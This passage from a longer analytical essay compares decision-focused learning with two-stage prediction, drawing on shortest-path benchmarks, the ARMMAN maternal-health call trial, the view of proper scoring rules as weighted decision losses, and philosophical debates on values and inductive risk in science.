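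This guarantee does not necessarily hold for the surrogates people use in practice. Elmachtoub and Grigas's guarantee for SPO+ covers only well-specified models, where Hu and colleagues expect the two-stage pipeline to do better anyway. The argument for using SPO+ with a misspecified model therefore rests mainly on experiments.

Their own experiment supports it, with a qualification. They generated the costs of 40 roads on a small grid from a degree-5 polynomial in five features, and trained three kinds of model on samples of 50 to 1,000 cases. When the model included the right polynomial terms, the two-stage pipeline could beat SPO+. When the model was plain linear, SPO+ chose better routes, though these could still be poor in absolute terms. When the model was flexible enough to approximate many kinds of curve, the two-stage pipeline's regret fell towards zero, almost as it did with the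 right polynomial terms, and SPO+ did worse.

Someone who wants to keep value judgements out of the predictor can therefore often use a more flexible model instead of changing the loss. That option is less attractive if there is too little data for a flexible model, or if people need a model simple enough to inspect.

### A shortest-path benchmark

A benchmark by Lee, Jin and Lee measures how much decision-focused learning can gain when the model must be simple. The task is again to find the cheapest path across a 5 × 5 grid with 40 roads. A linear predictor estimates the cost of each road from the features of the case. The researchers used 1,000 cases for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and ran everything with five random seeds.

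They generated the true costs by taking a weighted sum of the features, adding 3, dividing by 3.5, raising the result to a chosen power and adding 1. This power, the *degree*, controls how badly a straight line fits. For example, if the weighted sum rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the cost at degree 2 goes from 1.7 to 2.3 to 3.0, which is nearly a straight line. At degree 8 it goes from 1.3 to 3.9 to 18.3, which a straight line fits poorly.

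Normalised regret is the total extra cost of the chosen paths divided by the total cost of the best ones:

| Degree | Trained on squared error | Trained on SPO+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.120% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% |
| 8 | 15.4% | 4.4% |

At degree 2, the difference between the methods is far smaller than the variation between seeds, so they perform practically the same. At degree 8, for every 100 hours that the best routes would take, the routes chosen using the squared-error predictor take about 15 extra hours, and those chosen using the SPO+ predictor take about 4. Random noise narrows the relative gap. With every travel time multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, regret at degree 8 was 20.7% for squared error and 10.5% for SPO+.

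The size of the gain also depends on the task and the training method. In a second task, choosing which of 100 items to pack under a capacity limit, regret at degree 8 was 2.3% for squared error and 0.8% for SPO+. One older decision-focused method, which treats the solver as a black box, had about the same regret as squared error on the degree-8 paths (14.8%) and higher regret at degree 2 (0.5%). SPO+ took over 40 seconds to train on the path problem, compared with less than 10 for squared error.

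These are good results for decision-focused learning, but the conditions favour it. The true cost of every road is known in every training case, the test uses the objective the predictor was trained for, and the predictor has to be linear. The 11-point gap at degree 8 is the loss from training a predictor for accuracy while also requiring it to be linear. The earlier experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that much of the gap would close if the predictor were still trained for accuracy but did not have to be linear.

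### The maternal-health trial

The best real-world evidence comes from India. ARMMAN, a non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and 22% drop out within three months of enrolling. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are only enough workers to call a small fraction each week.

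The software that chooses whom to call is part of a system called SAHELI. It classes a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. From details such as her age, income and education, a neural network predicts her chance of being engaged next week for each combination of engaged or not this week and called or not. A formula turns these four probabilities into a score, the *Whittle index*, which estimates how much a call would add to her engagement now and in later weeks. Health workers call the women with the highest scores. This kind of problem is a *restless multi-armed bandit*. Each woman is an "arm" on which the planner can use one of a limited number of calls, and the arms are "restless" because a woman's engagement can change even if nobody calls her.

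Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, compared two ways of training this network on the records of 19,944 earlier participants. The two-stage version fitted the records as closely as possible. The decision-trained version maximised an estimate, made from the same records, of the engagement its choice of calls would have produced. It used an estimate because exact decision loss depends on how women who got no call would have responded to one, which nobody knows.

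The researchers randomly selected 9,000 women and divided them into three groups of 3,000. One group got no live calls. For six weeks, 300 women a week in each of the other two groups got a call. All three groups continued to get the automated messages, and the researchers followed them for four more weeks.

The main outcome was the cumulative engagement drop, which is each woman's engagement at the start (1 or 0) minus her engagement in a given week, summed over all women and weeks. The control group's total was 1,765. The decision-focused group's total was 560 (31%) lower, and the two-stage group's was 181 (10%) lower. These totals count weeks of engagement, so a woman who stops listening for four weeks adds four. Each treated group got 1,800 calls, which is about one extra engaged week for every three decision-focused calls and one for every ten two-stage calls.

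*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) could be read as saying that the decision-focused group prevented 560 more drops than the two-stage group. The 2023 paper makes clear that both groups' figures are comparisons with the control group, so the decision-focused group prevented 379 more drops than the two-stage group.

### How strong the trial evidence is

The decision-focused group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.024), while the two-stage group did not (p = 0.48). A footnote to these tests refers to an erratum in the appendix. The paper does not report a direct test between the two methods on this outcome, and they may not differ just because one result is significant and the other is not. The published coefficients are 0.19 and 0.06 engaged weeks per woman, respectively, and their p-values imply a standard error of about 0.085 for each.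 A direct test would give a p-value of roughly 0.12. The trial is decent evidence that decision-focused calls work, but weaker evidence that they work better than two-stage calls.

The researchers do report significant differences between the methods in how women's listening changed after a call. Women in the decision-focused group listened to about 17 seconds more of each message in the two weeks after a call than in the two weeks before, compared with about 7 seconds more in the two-stage group. But the two methods select different women to call, and a method that tends to select women whose listening has temporarily dropped will show more improvement even if the calls have no effect.

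Results for the two-stage system have also varied widely between studies. In April 2021 it cut engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls, about as much as the decision-focused system did later. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *Decision-Focused Evaluation* that two further studies, in January and May 2022, did not replicate this result. The difference between years is as large as the difference between methods in the trial, so a single trial cannot establish how much decision-focused learning adds.

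Prediction error did not explain the differences between those three studies. Average error was lowest in May 2022, at 0.30, but the system performed better in April 2021, when the error was 0.33. The researchers also measured how far the 200 women with the highest predicted scores were from their places in a ranking based on later outcomes. The average displacement, as a share of the whole list, was 0.44 in April 2021, 0.50 in January 2022 and 0.49 in May 2022, which matches the order of the results. With only three studies and a measure chosen afterwards, this is suggestive at best. But a random choice would score about 0.5, so by this measure the two-stage rankings in 2022 were hardly better than chance.

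### Why the less accurate model chose better

After the trial, Verma, Mate and colleagues estimated each woman's true probabilities from her behaviour during the study and used them to work out who should have been called:

| Measure | Decision-trained | Accuracy-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, women who should have been called | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Log loss, all women | 0.79 | 0.42 |
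| Log loss, women who should have been called | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of top-ranked women who should have been called | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The decision-trained network was clearly worse at predicting behaviour overall, but slightly better at predicting it for the women who mattered most to the decision, and much better at finding those women.

The value of a call depends on the difference between two probabilities, and a model can get both roughly right while getting the difference wrong. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of engagement from 0.80 to 0.82 and another's from 0.30 to 0.45, so the second woman would benefit more. A model that predicts 0.78 and 0.85 for the first woman and 0.33 and 0.38 for the second has an average error of about 0.04, but the call would go to the first woman because her predicted gain is larger. A model that predicts 0.60 and 0.62 for the first and 0.50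 and 0.65 for the second has an average error of 0.20, but the call would go to the second woman because both predicted gains are correct.

The training records made this mistake more likely. Only 3% of the recorded weekly changes followed a call, so a network trained to fit the records learns mostly how women behave when nobody calls them. Verma, Mate and colleagues acknowledge that this hurt the two-stage model. An accuracy-trained model designed to estimate the effect of a call might have narrowed the gap, but the trial did not include one.

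Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, had already found the same pattern in records from an earlier ARMMAN study. They estimated that 126 calls over seven weeks would lead women to listen to about 50 more messages with decision-focused learning, and about 15 more with the two-stage method or random calls. The choice of training loss also changed who would get help, with women who had already given birth making up 2.8% of those chosen by the decision-focused method and 13% by the two-stage method.

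Both research groups found in simulations that decision-focused learning had its largest advantage when data were scarce. The theory that the two-stage pipeline learns faster doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it assumes a model of the right form and training data that include the cost of every option. ARMMAN's records don't meet the second assumption, since they include only what happened after the action taken.

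### What the trial counted as success

The trial's objective gives a reward of 1 for each woman who is engaged in a given week and 0 for each who is not. This is a value judgement, although it looks like a neutral count. It makes a week of listening equally valuable whether a woman's risk of complications is high or low, and it gives no weight to how the calls are shared out. The decision-trained network learned its probabilities by maximising this reward.

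Engagement is also only a means to better health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study of what the women knew and did. The researchers randomly assigned 34,453 women either to a group in which the decision-focused system chose whom to call or to a control group. Interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in then completed 1,554 interviews with women who had received a call and similar women in the control group whom the system would have chosen.

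According to the 2026 chapter, 28% of the women who had received calls were still taking iron tablets after delivery, against 23% of the controls (p = 0.098). For calcium, the figures were 31% and 24% (p = 0.041). Average scores on a question about the baby's birth weight were 0.84 and 0.77 (p = 0.008). The chapter describes all three differences as significant, although the one for iron misses the usual 0.05 threshold and the interviews also covered other health topics. The study is evidence that the calls help, but it does not show which training method is better because it had no two-stage group.

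ARMMAN's staff did not fully agree with the objective. In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they said the system gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. They considered listening much less important for low-risk mothers, who have other resources and people to rely on. They also had goals that a weekly count does not capture. For example, because the messages repeat some content, it may be better for one woman to hear a message every few weeks than for another to hear every message.

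Jain and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, writing a new reward by hand, in a simulation based on 2,127 women. The new reward was the same whether or not a low-risk woman listened, so calling her would gain nothing. The calls went to high-risk women, but 388 of the 597 women in that group had no chance of getting one, because the planner still maximised total listening and kept choosing the women whose listening would rise most.

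The paper's alternative uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of desired behaviour. A manager gives an instruction such as "move calls from the low-risk groups to the high-risk groups". The software edits past call schedules to follow it, then finds rewards that would make the edited schedules likely. In the simulation, the method moved calls to high-risk women and left only 7 of them with no chance of a call. High-risk women listened more and low-risk women listened less, which the staff thought might be an acceptable trade-off. The manager sees a forecast of these effects before approving the new rewards. ARMMAN had not put the method into use when the paper appeared.

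The predicted probabilities stay fixed during this process, and only the rewards change. This works best if the probabilities are reasonably accurate for everyone a new reward might favour. In the trial, decision-focused training made the network less accurate across the whole group but better on the women the original reward ranked highest, so its probabilities would probably be a worse starting point for a manager with different priorities.

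## Whether accuracy is a neutral standard

The standard accuracy measures for probability forecasts contain implicit cost ratios. Each measure is mathematically the same as a weighted sum of the losses of many decision makers with different cost ratios, and the measures differ in whose losses they weight most. A predictor trained for accuracy therefore depends on cost ratios too, although it can seem safer than a decision-trained one to a manager with new priorities because nobody gave it a cost ratio.

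### Accuracy as a sum of many people's losses

Suppose many people read the same forecast, which gives a storm probability q. Anyone caught unprotected loses 1 unit, and protection costs t units, where t varies from person to person. Someone who knew the weather in advance would pay for protection only before a storm. Compared with that, a false alarm wastes t, and a miss costs 1 − t, because the person loses 1 but saves the price of protection. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is therefore (1 − t)/t, which makes the decision threshold t, so each person buys protection when q is above t. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this cost model to a 1922 article on weather warnings.

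Now add up everyone's losses, giving the people at each threshold t a weight w(t). If the storm comes, everyone with a threshold above q is caught out. If it doesn't, everyone with a threshold below q has wasted money. The totals are

loss if the storm comes = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, over thresholds from q to 1

loss if it does not = ∫ t w(t) dt, over thresholds from 0 to q

where the integral sign means "add up over all thresholds in the range". Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that this construction covers all proper scoring rules. Whatever the weights, the sum is a proper scoring rule, and essentially every proper scoring rule is such a sum for some choice of weights.

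Suppose the true chance of a storm is p and the forecast reports q. A person with threshold t makes the best available choice whenever p and q are on the same side of t. Only people whose thresholds lie between p and q choose wrongly, and each of them loses |t − p| more than necessary on average. If q = p, nobody chooses wrongly, so the truth gives the lowest expected total for any weights and the sum is proper. If every range of thresholds has some weight, any other report gives a higher expected total, and the rule is *strictly* proper.

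### The weights in squared error and log loss

With a constant weight of 2, the two totals are

storm: ∫ 2(1 − t) dt from q to 1 = (1 − q)²

no storm: ∫ 2t dt from 0 to q = q²

This is the Brier score, or squared error. If the forecast is 0.7 and the storm comes, the people with thresholds above 0.7 lose a weighted total of 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. Flores and colleagues state the result with a weight of 1, which gives half the squared error, but the missing factor of 2 does not change which forecasts score best.

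With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), one factor cancels in each integral:

storm: ∫ (1/t) dt from q to 1 = −ln q

no storm: ∫ 1/(1 − t) dt from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q)

Log loss gives a threshold of 0.5 a weight of 4 and a threshold of 0.01 a weight of about 101, so it favours people who think one error is many times worse than the other. Cost ratios from 1 to 10 get the same total weight as those from 10 to 100, or from 100 to 1,000. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so the range from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as the range from 0.50 to 0.51.

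The choice between squared error and log loss makes a large difference for rare events. Suppose one forecaster reports a 1% chance as 0.1%, and another reports a 50.9% chance as 50%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, so squared error penalises them equally on average, but log loss penalises the first mistake about 87 times as much as the second. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner considering the risk of fire. A probability of 0.01 justifies paying far more for insurance than a probability of 0.0001, so log loss suits this decision fairly well. But nobody would insure differently at one in a million than at one in ten million, and log loss still gives that difference a great deal of weight.

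The *hit rate*, the share of yes-or-no verdicts that turn out to be correct, is usually just called "accuracy" in machine-learning papers. It has all its weight at 0.5, so it suits someone who considers a false alarm as bad as a miss. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that at two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported it. They point out that using it in criminal sentencing means treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

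### Decision training puts all the weight in one place

The doctor with a cost ratio of 4 loses 1 for an unneeded treatment and 4 for a missed case. These losses are five times those of the person with a threshold of 0.2 in the storm example (0.2 and 0.8). Training on this doctor's decision loss therefore minimises the same kind of sum, with a weight of 5 at 0.2 and no weight elsewhere.

| Training measure | Weight at threshold t | Whose decisions count |
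|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | everyone's, equally across thresholds |
| Log loss | 1/(t(1 − t)) | everyone's, but mostly people with very lopsided costs |
| Hit rate | all at 0.5 | people who consider the two errors equally bad |
| Decision loss for cost ratio k | all at 1/(1 + k) | people with that cost ratio |

The same scheme covers choices among more than two actions. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that any loss from acting on a forecast of a yes-or-no outcome becomes a proper scoring rule once the user picks the best action for each forecast. A doctor who can discharge, test or treat a patient might have one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating, so the decision loss has weight at both thresholds. The scheme does not cover forecasts of quantities, such as the travel times in the routing examples.

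Accuracy training and decision training differ in how much they concentrate weight on particular thresholds, and there are many options in between. In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) propose a family of smooth weight curves that runs from log loss through squared error to a spike at a single threshold. They use the term "tailoring" for choosing a curve that peaks near the threshold of interest. Flores and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to every threshold between the lowest and highest plausible ones, and no weight to thresholds outside that range.

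### When the weights affect the forecasts

If a model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data, every strictly proper rule selects them, whatever its weights. Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) explain in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* that the reason to prefer one rule is then statistical efficiency, which favours log loss. Decision loss for a single cost ratio is proper but not strictly proper, so it can select badly wrong forecasts even in this ideal case.

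For a forecast q close to the true probability p, the extra loss is roughly ½w(p)(q − p)², so each smooth rule behaves like a weighted squared error. When the model is misspecified, training therefore fits it closely where the weight w(p) is high and leaves larger errors elsewhere.

Buja and colleagues show this with an artificial example by the statisticians David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti. The true probability rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square. Cases with a probability of 0.3 lie on a line that leaves the corner at 27 degrees, and cases with a probability of 0.5 lie on a line at 45 degrees. In a logistic regression, the standard simple model for probabilities, the lines of equal probability are always parallel, so the model can match either of these lines but not both. When it was trained with log loss on 4,000 simulated cases, its 0.3 line was roughly parallel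 to the true 0.5 line. When it was trained with weights concentrated around 0.3, its 0.3 line matched the true one almost exactly.

The effect was smaller in diabetes records for 724 people. Tailoring the weights to a threshold of 0.9 gave significantly lower losses than using log loss for a user with a threshold of 0.95. The improvement was borderline at 0.9, and a user with a threshold of 0.5 did slightly worse.

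A simulation by Elliott and colleagues shows that the choice between two ordinary accuracy measures can have the same kind of effect. The true log-odds of the event (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are the square root of a number x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The model wrongly assumes that the log-odds are a fixed multiple of x. With a million simulated cases, log loss selects a multiple of 0.43 and squared error selects 0.57. From these values one can work out how often each version leads to the wrong decision:

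| User's threshold | Wrong decisions, log loss | Wrong decisions, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 35% |

Squared error serves the first user better and log loss the second, as their weights would suggest, even though neither model was given a cost ratio.

Misspecification does not always have this effect. In another simulation by Elliott and colleagues, the true relation, the model and the data were all symmetric around zero, and six different scoring rules led to nearly the same model. They consider such symmetry unlikely in practice.

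The effect can also appear in medical data. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer when a woman's risk exceeds a threshold, but experts disagree on whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared a standard model with a version modified during training to use a 2% threshold. The modified version had a worse overall log loss (0.193 against 0.155), but when they counted only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its log loss was about 20% lower than the standard model's. In this single data set, the model with the better overall accuracy score would have been the worse choice for the doctors using it.

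### The argument that accuracy is an unexamined cost function

These results support an argument against treating accuracy as neutral:

1. Training a model to predict the probability of an event accurately means minimising a proper scoring rule.
2. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of the losses of people with different decision thresholds.
3. If the model cannot represent the truth, the weights generally determine which of these people get the worse decisions.
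4. Most models in use cannot represent the truth.
5. How much one person's losses should count relative to another's is a value judgement.
6. Therefore, choosing a measure of accuracy usually involves a value judgement, and someone who uses the default measure makes that judgement without examining it.

The theorem behind the second premise shows only that squared error works *as if* someone had weighted all thresholds equally, which nobody need have intended. A meteorologist may pick log loss because it uses data efficiently, without considering who will read the forecast. But the errors harm the same readers whatever the meteorologist intended, so the argument still holds if "accuracy contains costs" is a claim about effects rather than motives. The costs implied by an accuracy measure also need not be those of any real person, whereas a decision-trained predictor usually reflects a particular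 party's costs.

The premise that models cannot represent the truth is easier to dispute. It is plausible for a short formula that doctors can check by hand, but less plausible for a flexible model trained on millions of records. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help linear models most and flexible ones much less. The choice of weights matters less as the model improves, so the argument is strongest when the model is simple or data are scarce, which is also when decision-focused learning has the most to offer.

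One could also defend a measure of accuracy without mentioning decisions. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proved that squared error is the only measure, up to scale, with four desirable properties. One of them, which Selten called neutrality, requires that reporting q when the true probability is p be as bad as reporting p when the true probability is q. Log loss fails this test. Reporting 0 for an event with a 1% chance has an infinite expected loss, while reporting 1% for an impossible event has a loss of about 0.01. But the two mistakes are equally bad for every p and q only if the weights are constant, so this kind of neutrality is another form of equal weighting, which a homeowner whose insurance depends on the forecast has good reason to reject.

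### Impartiality among users

A better defence of accuracy accepts that accuracy measures have weights and argues that spreading them widely is fair. A public forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecast. Training for one cost ratio would ignore users with other ratios, while squared error and log loss give some weight to every threshold. Levinstein calls the Brier score "the most egalitarian of all scoring rules" with respect to the decisions that its user expects to face. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, in *Optimal binary prediction for group decision making* (2010), derive conditions under which the standard methods based on log loss and squared error are best for a whole group of users, even with a misspecified model. This defence is a good reply to the claim that accuracy training and decision training are equally partial because both involve costs. Weighing everyone's interests still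 involves value judgements, but it doesn't take sides in the way that training for one user's costs does.

Even so, a fair compromise can serve some users badly. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a fisherman and a restaurant owner in a coastal town. The fisherman could die at sea in an unexpected storm, so he stays at home when the chance of one is above 25%. The restaurant owner loses more by sending staff home on a fine day than by keeping them at work in a storm, so she sends them home only when the chance is above 75%. Buja and colleagues prove that one shared model can never achieve a lower total weighted loss than the best separate models, each trained for one threshold. If the model is misspecified, the shared model's loss can be much higher, and the extra loss may not fall equally on the fisherman and the restaurant owner. Elliott and colleagues write that by choosing a scoring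 rule, the forecaster is "implicitly favoring certain decision makers over others".

It is also unclear what equal treatment requires. Squared error gives equal weight to equal ranges of thresholds, while log loss gives equal weight to equal ratios of costs, so equality is not a reason to prefer either. Even the equal weights in squared error depend on how each person's costs are scaled. The weights are equal when a false alarm and a miss together cost each person 1 unit. If a miss alone costs each person 1 unit instead, squared error gives a person with a threshold of 0.1 nine times the weight of a person with a threshold of 0.9.

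Squared error weights all thresholds equally, but that does not give each person equal weight. The clinicians who discussed surgery for ovarian tumours had thresholds from 5% to 40%. Squared error puts 35% of its weight in that range and 60% above it, on thresholds that none of them had. A forecaster who knows the users could match the weights to their thresholds, and perhaps to how much is at stake for each of them. That would be fairer to those users, but the forecaster would have to ask about their values before training the model.

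A forecaster also cannot always avoid choosing between measures by doing well on all of them at once. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, studied forecasters who learn case by case, with no assumptions about how the outcomes arise. They proved that no such forecaster can guarantee doing about as well as the better of two simple predictors on every bounded proper scoring rule at once, but that this guarantee is possible for a large class of scoring rules that includes squared error and log loss.

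### Choices made before the loss

Some value judgements enter a predictor before anyone chooses a loss. One is the choice of target variable: ARMMAN's networks predicted listening, and no scoring rule could have turned that into a prediction of health. Another is how much weight each record gets. An ordinary average weights all records equally, so a group with few records has little influence on a misspecified model, and its members may get worse predictions. Giving that group's records extra weight would shift some of the error onto other people.

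## The philosophical dispute over values in scientific judgement

Philosophers of science argued about value judgements in the assessment of evidence long before decision-focused learning existed. Many of them held the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values may influence what scientists study and how people use the results, but not whether the evidence supports a claim. According to Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers separated the discovery of a claim from its justification partly to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. The best-known challenge to the ideal concerns *inductive risk*, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

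### The argument from inductive risk

Scientists choose their topics and have personal biases, but this does little damage to the value-free ideal. Its defenders can reply that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to suppress their biases. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist:

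1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, in the ethical sense, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Anyone would want much better evidence about the drug. The expected-cost model quantifies the difference. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is k times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, one should accept it only when its probability exceeds k/(1 + k). If k is 999 for the drug and 4 for the buckles, the thresholds are 0.999 and 0.8.

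Rudner makes the same point about statistical tests. A researcher who uses the 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, and no theory shows that one in twenty is the right risk to take. Rudner argues that any adequate account of scientific method has to include these decisions, whether or not researchers think about them, and that researchers who ignore them will make them haphazardly. In Rudner's view, objectivity requires being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains. Seventy years later, critics of unexamined accuracy measures make much the same complaint.

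Hempel, who introduced the phrase "inductive risk", accepted part of this argument in *Science and Human Values* (1960). A rule for accepting hypotheses can accept a true one, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one, and nobody can call the rule good or bad without attaching values to these four outcomes. But Hempel thought that in pure research, where nobody has an application in view, these values come from the aim of building a reliable, extensive and systematic body of information. On this view, premise 4 is right about drugs and belt buckles, but the stakes in pure research are not ethical.

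### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the argument to reject its first premise, that scientists accept hypotheses. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead.

Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. A physician may want to give it to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose tests give the hypothesis a probability of 0.98. If the physician considers using a bad batch 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, the physician needs a probability above 0.999 and should discard the batch. A vet with a ratio of 9 needs only a probability above 0.9 and should use it. Any single verdict on the batch is therefore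 wrong for one of them. Adopting the strictest standard would lead to the wrong choice for people who need less certainty. The problem is worse for scientific laws, which people use in many kinds of decisions.

In a two-stage pipeline, the predictor supplies the 0.98 and each user applies a threshold, just as Jeffrey proposed. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal faced serious difficulties, since there was no satisfactory theory of how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. These difficulties are smaller for a medical risk predictor, which gives a probability for every patient, and researchers can check its calibration against the outcomes of thousands of patients. Jeffrey's proposal therefore suits risk predictors better than it suits the scientific laws for which he thought it most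 necessary.

Jeffrey's argument less obviously counts against decision-focused learning. Jeffrey also allowed the scientist to make a separate decision for each use of the vaccine, and training one predictor on the physician's loss function and another on the vet's would automate this. The argument rules out only giving the physician's predictor to the vet.

### Settling on a probability

Rudner had already considered the idea that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 0.98 is accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.98, and so still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. Douglas has since objected that this starts a regress, in which each probability needs another to describe how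 sure the scientist is of it.

The regress isn't a convincing objection to having degrees of belief, because someone can be fairly confident of rain without first accepting a statement about that confidence. Publishing a number is different, because someone has to choose the number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who must communicate their results in a particular form. For example, an adviser who must describe a risk as low, medium or high has to round it up or down when it is close to a boundary, and the two mistakes may do very different amounts of harm.

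Rudner's answer has a precise counterpart when a model is too simple to represent the truth. In the simulation by Elliott and colleagues, where the model wrongly assumed that the log-odds were a multiple of x, log loss and squared error selected different multiples from the same million cases. The two versions give different probabilities:

| x | True probability | Trained with log loss | Trained with squared error |
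|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| 6 | 92% | 93% | 97% |

Someone with a decision threshold of 95% would act wrongly at x = 6 using the squared-error figure and rightly using the log-loss figure. A scientist who follows Jeffrey's advice and uses this model still has to choose between the two, and the choice affects who makes mistakes. Jeffrey partly concedes this in a footnote about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who treated the support that evidence gives a hypothesis as a matter of logic but described the choice of a formula for measuring that support as a practical decision.

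This supports Rudner's conclusion, but for a different reason. Rudner's argument depends on evidence being incomplete, whereas a million cases leave almost no doubt about which multiple each loss selects. The disagreement comes from the form of the model, so a more flexible model would remove it but more data would not. A scientist could also publish both sets of figures and explain that they are approximations.

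### Accepting a claim without acting on it

In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgements?*, Levi (1960) disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. He thought that scientists do accept hypotheses, and that they can do so without weighing the practical consequences. Giving up acceptance to save neutrality was, in a phrase that Audi (1982) quotes in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, "like crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Levi's version of neutrality allows that adopting rules of inference may involve a value judgement, and requires only that scientists who have adopted them need not make any more.

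The main support for this view is that accepting a claim differs from acting on it. Audi argues that a scientist may accept that Rudner's drug is not toxic, yet plan more tests and oppose giving it to the public. The same scientist might take the drug if the only alternative were death. All these choices are compatible with the same belief about the drug, so the stakes of any one choice need not determine the belief. Levi also argued, in *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), that scientists can use standard statistical methods without taking "accept" to mean "act on".

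Mistakes still do harm in Levi's theory, but the harm is to inquiry. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, describes how Levi later made this idea precise. An inquirer wants to avoid error and to get an informative answer. The index of boldness, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much risk of error the inquirer will take to get such an answer. The inquirer divides this index by the number of possible answers and rejects every answer whose probability is lower than the result.

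Suppose four possible causes of an outbreak have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. With a boldness of 0.5, the cut-off is 0.125, so the inquirer rejects only the last cause. With a boldness of 1, the cut-off is 0.25, so the inquirer rejects the last three causes and accepts the first. With a boldness of 0, the inquirer rejects nothing. Boldness is a kind of value, but setting it doesn't require anyone to say how bad the outbreak is.

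Researchers are in a similar position if they train with log loss because it uses data efficiently, or prefer squared error because of the properties that Selten proved. These are reasons of inquiry, and Levi's distinction shows that such researchers need not have compared how much mistakes would harm different people. But these reasons don't make the results impartial. If the model is misspecified, the fisherman and the restaurant owner will still make different numbers of mistakes.

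Levi's distinction also depends on someone deciding whether to act. If a bank's software automatically blocks any card payment it classifies as fraudulent, accepting that the payment is fraudulent and acting on that claim are a single step. Rudner's argument then applies directly, and whoever sets the cut-off is deciding how many honest customers the software may turn away.

### Values in the choice of method

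Scientists make many decisions before they can calculate a probability. Douglas extends the argument from inductive risk to the choice of methods, the characterisation of data and the interpretation of results. Her best-known case is research on dioxins, in which scientists expose laboratory rats to the chemicals and look for liver cancer. Pathologists then classify tissue samples, some of which are borderline. Calling these cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, but calling them harmless may leave the public at risk.

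This is a bigger problem for Jeffrey than the regress. If pathologists have already classified borderline cases in one direction, a user who receives the final probability cannot remove the effect by choosing a different threshold. The pathologists could report a range instead. If 12 of 50 exposed rats clearly have cancer and 6 are borderline, the cancer rate is between 24% and 36%. This works well for one doubtful classification, but a study with dozens of doubtful steps could produce a range too wide to be useful.

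Trained predictors have the same problem because they learn from labels. ARMMAN's system, for example, counted a woman as engaged if she listened for more than 30 seconds. A 60-second cut-off would have counted some of the same women as disengaged, and might have changed who got a call. The accuracy-trained and decision-trained networks both used the 30-second rule. Douglas's extension therefore applies well to machine learning, but it gives no reason to prefer either training method.

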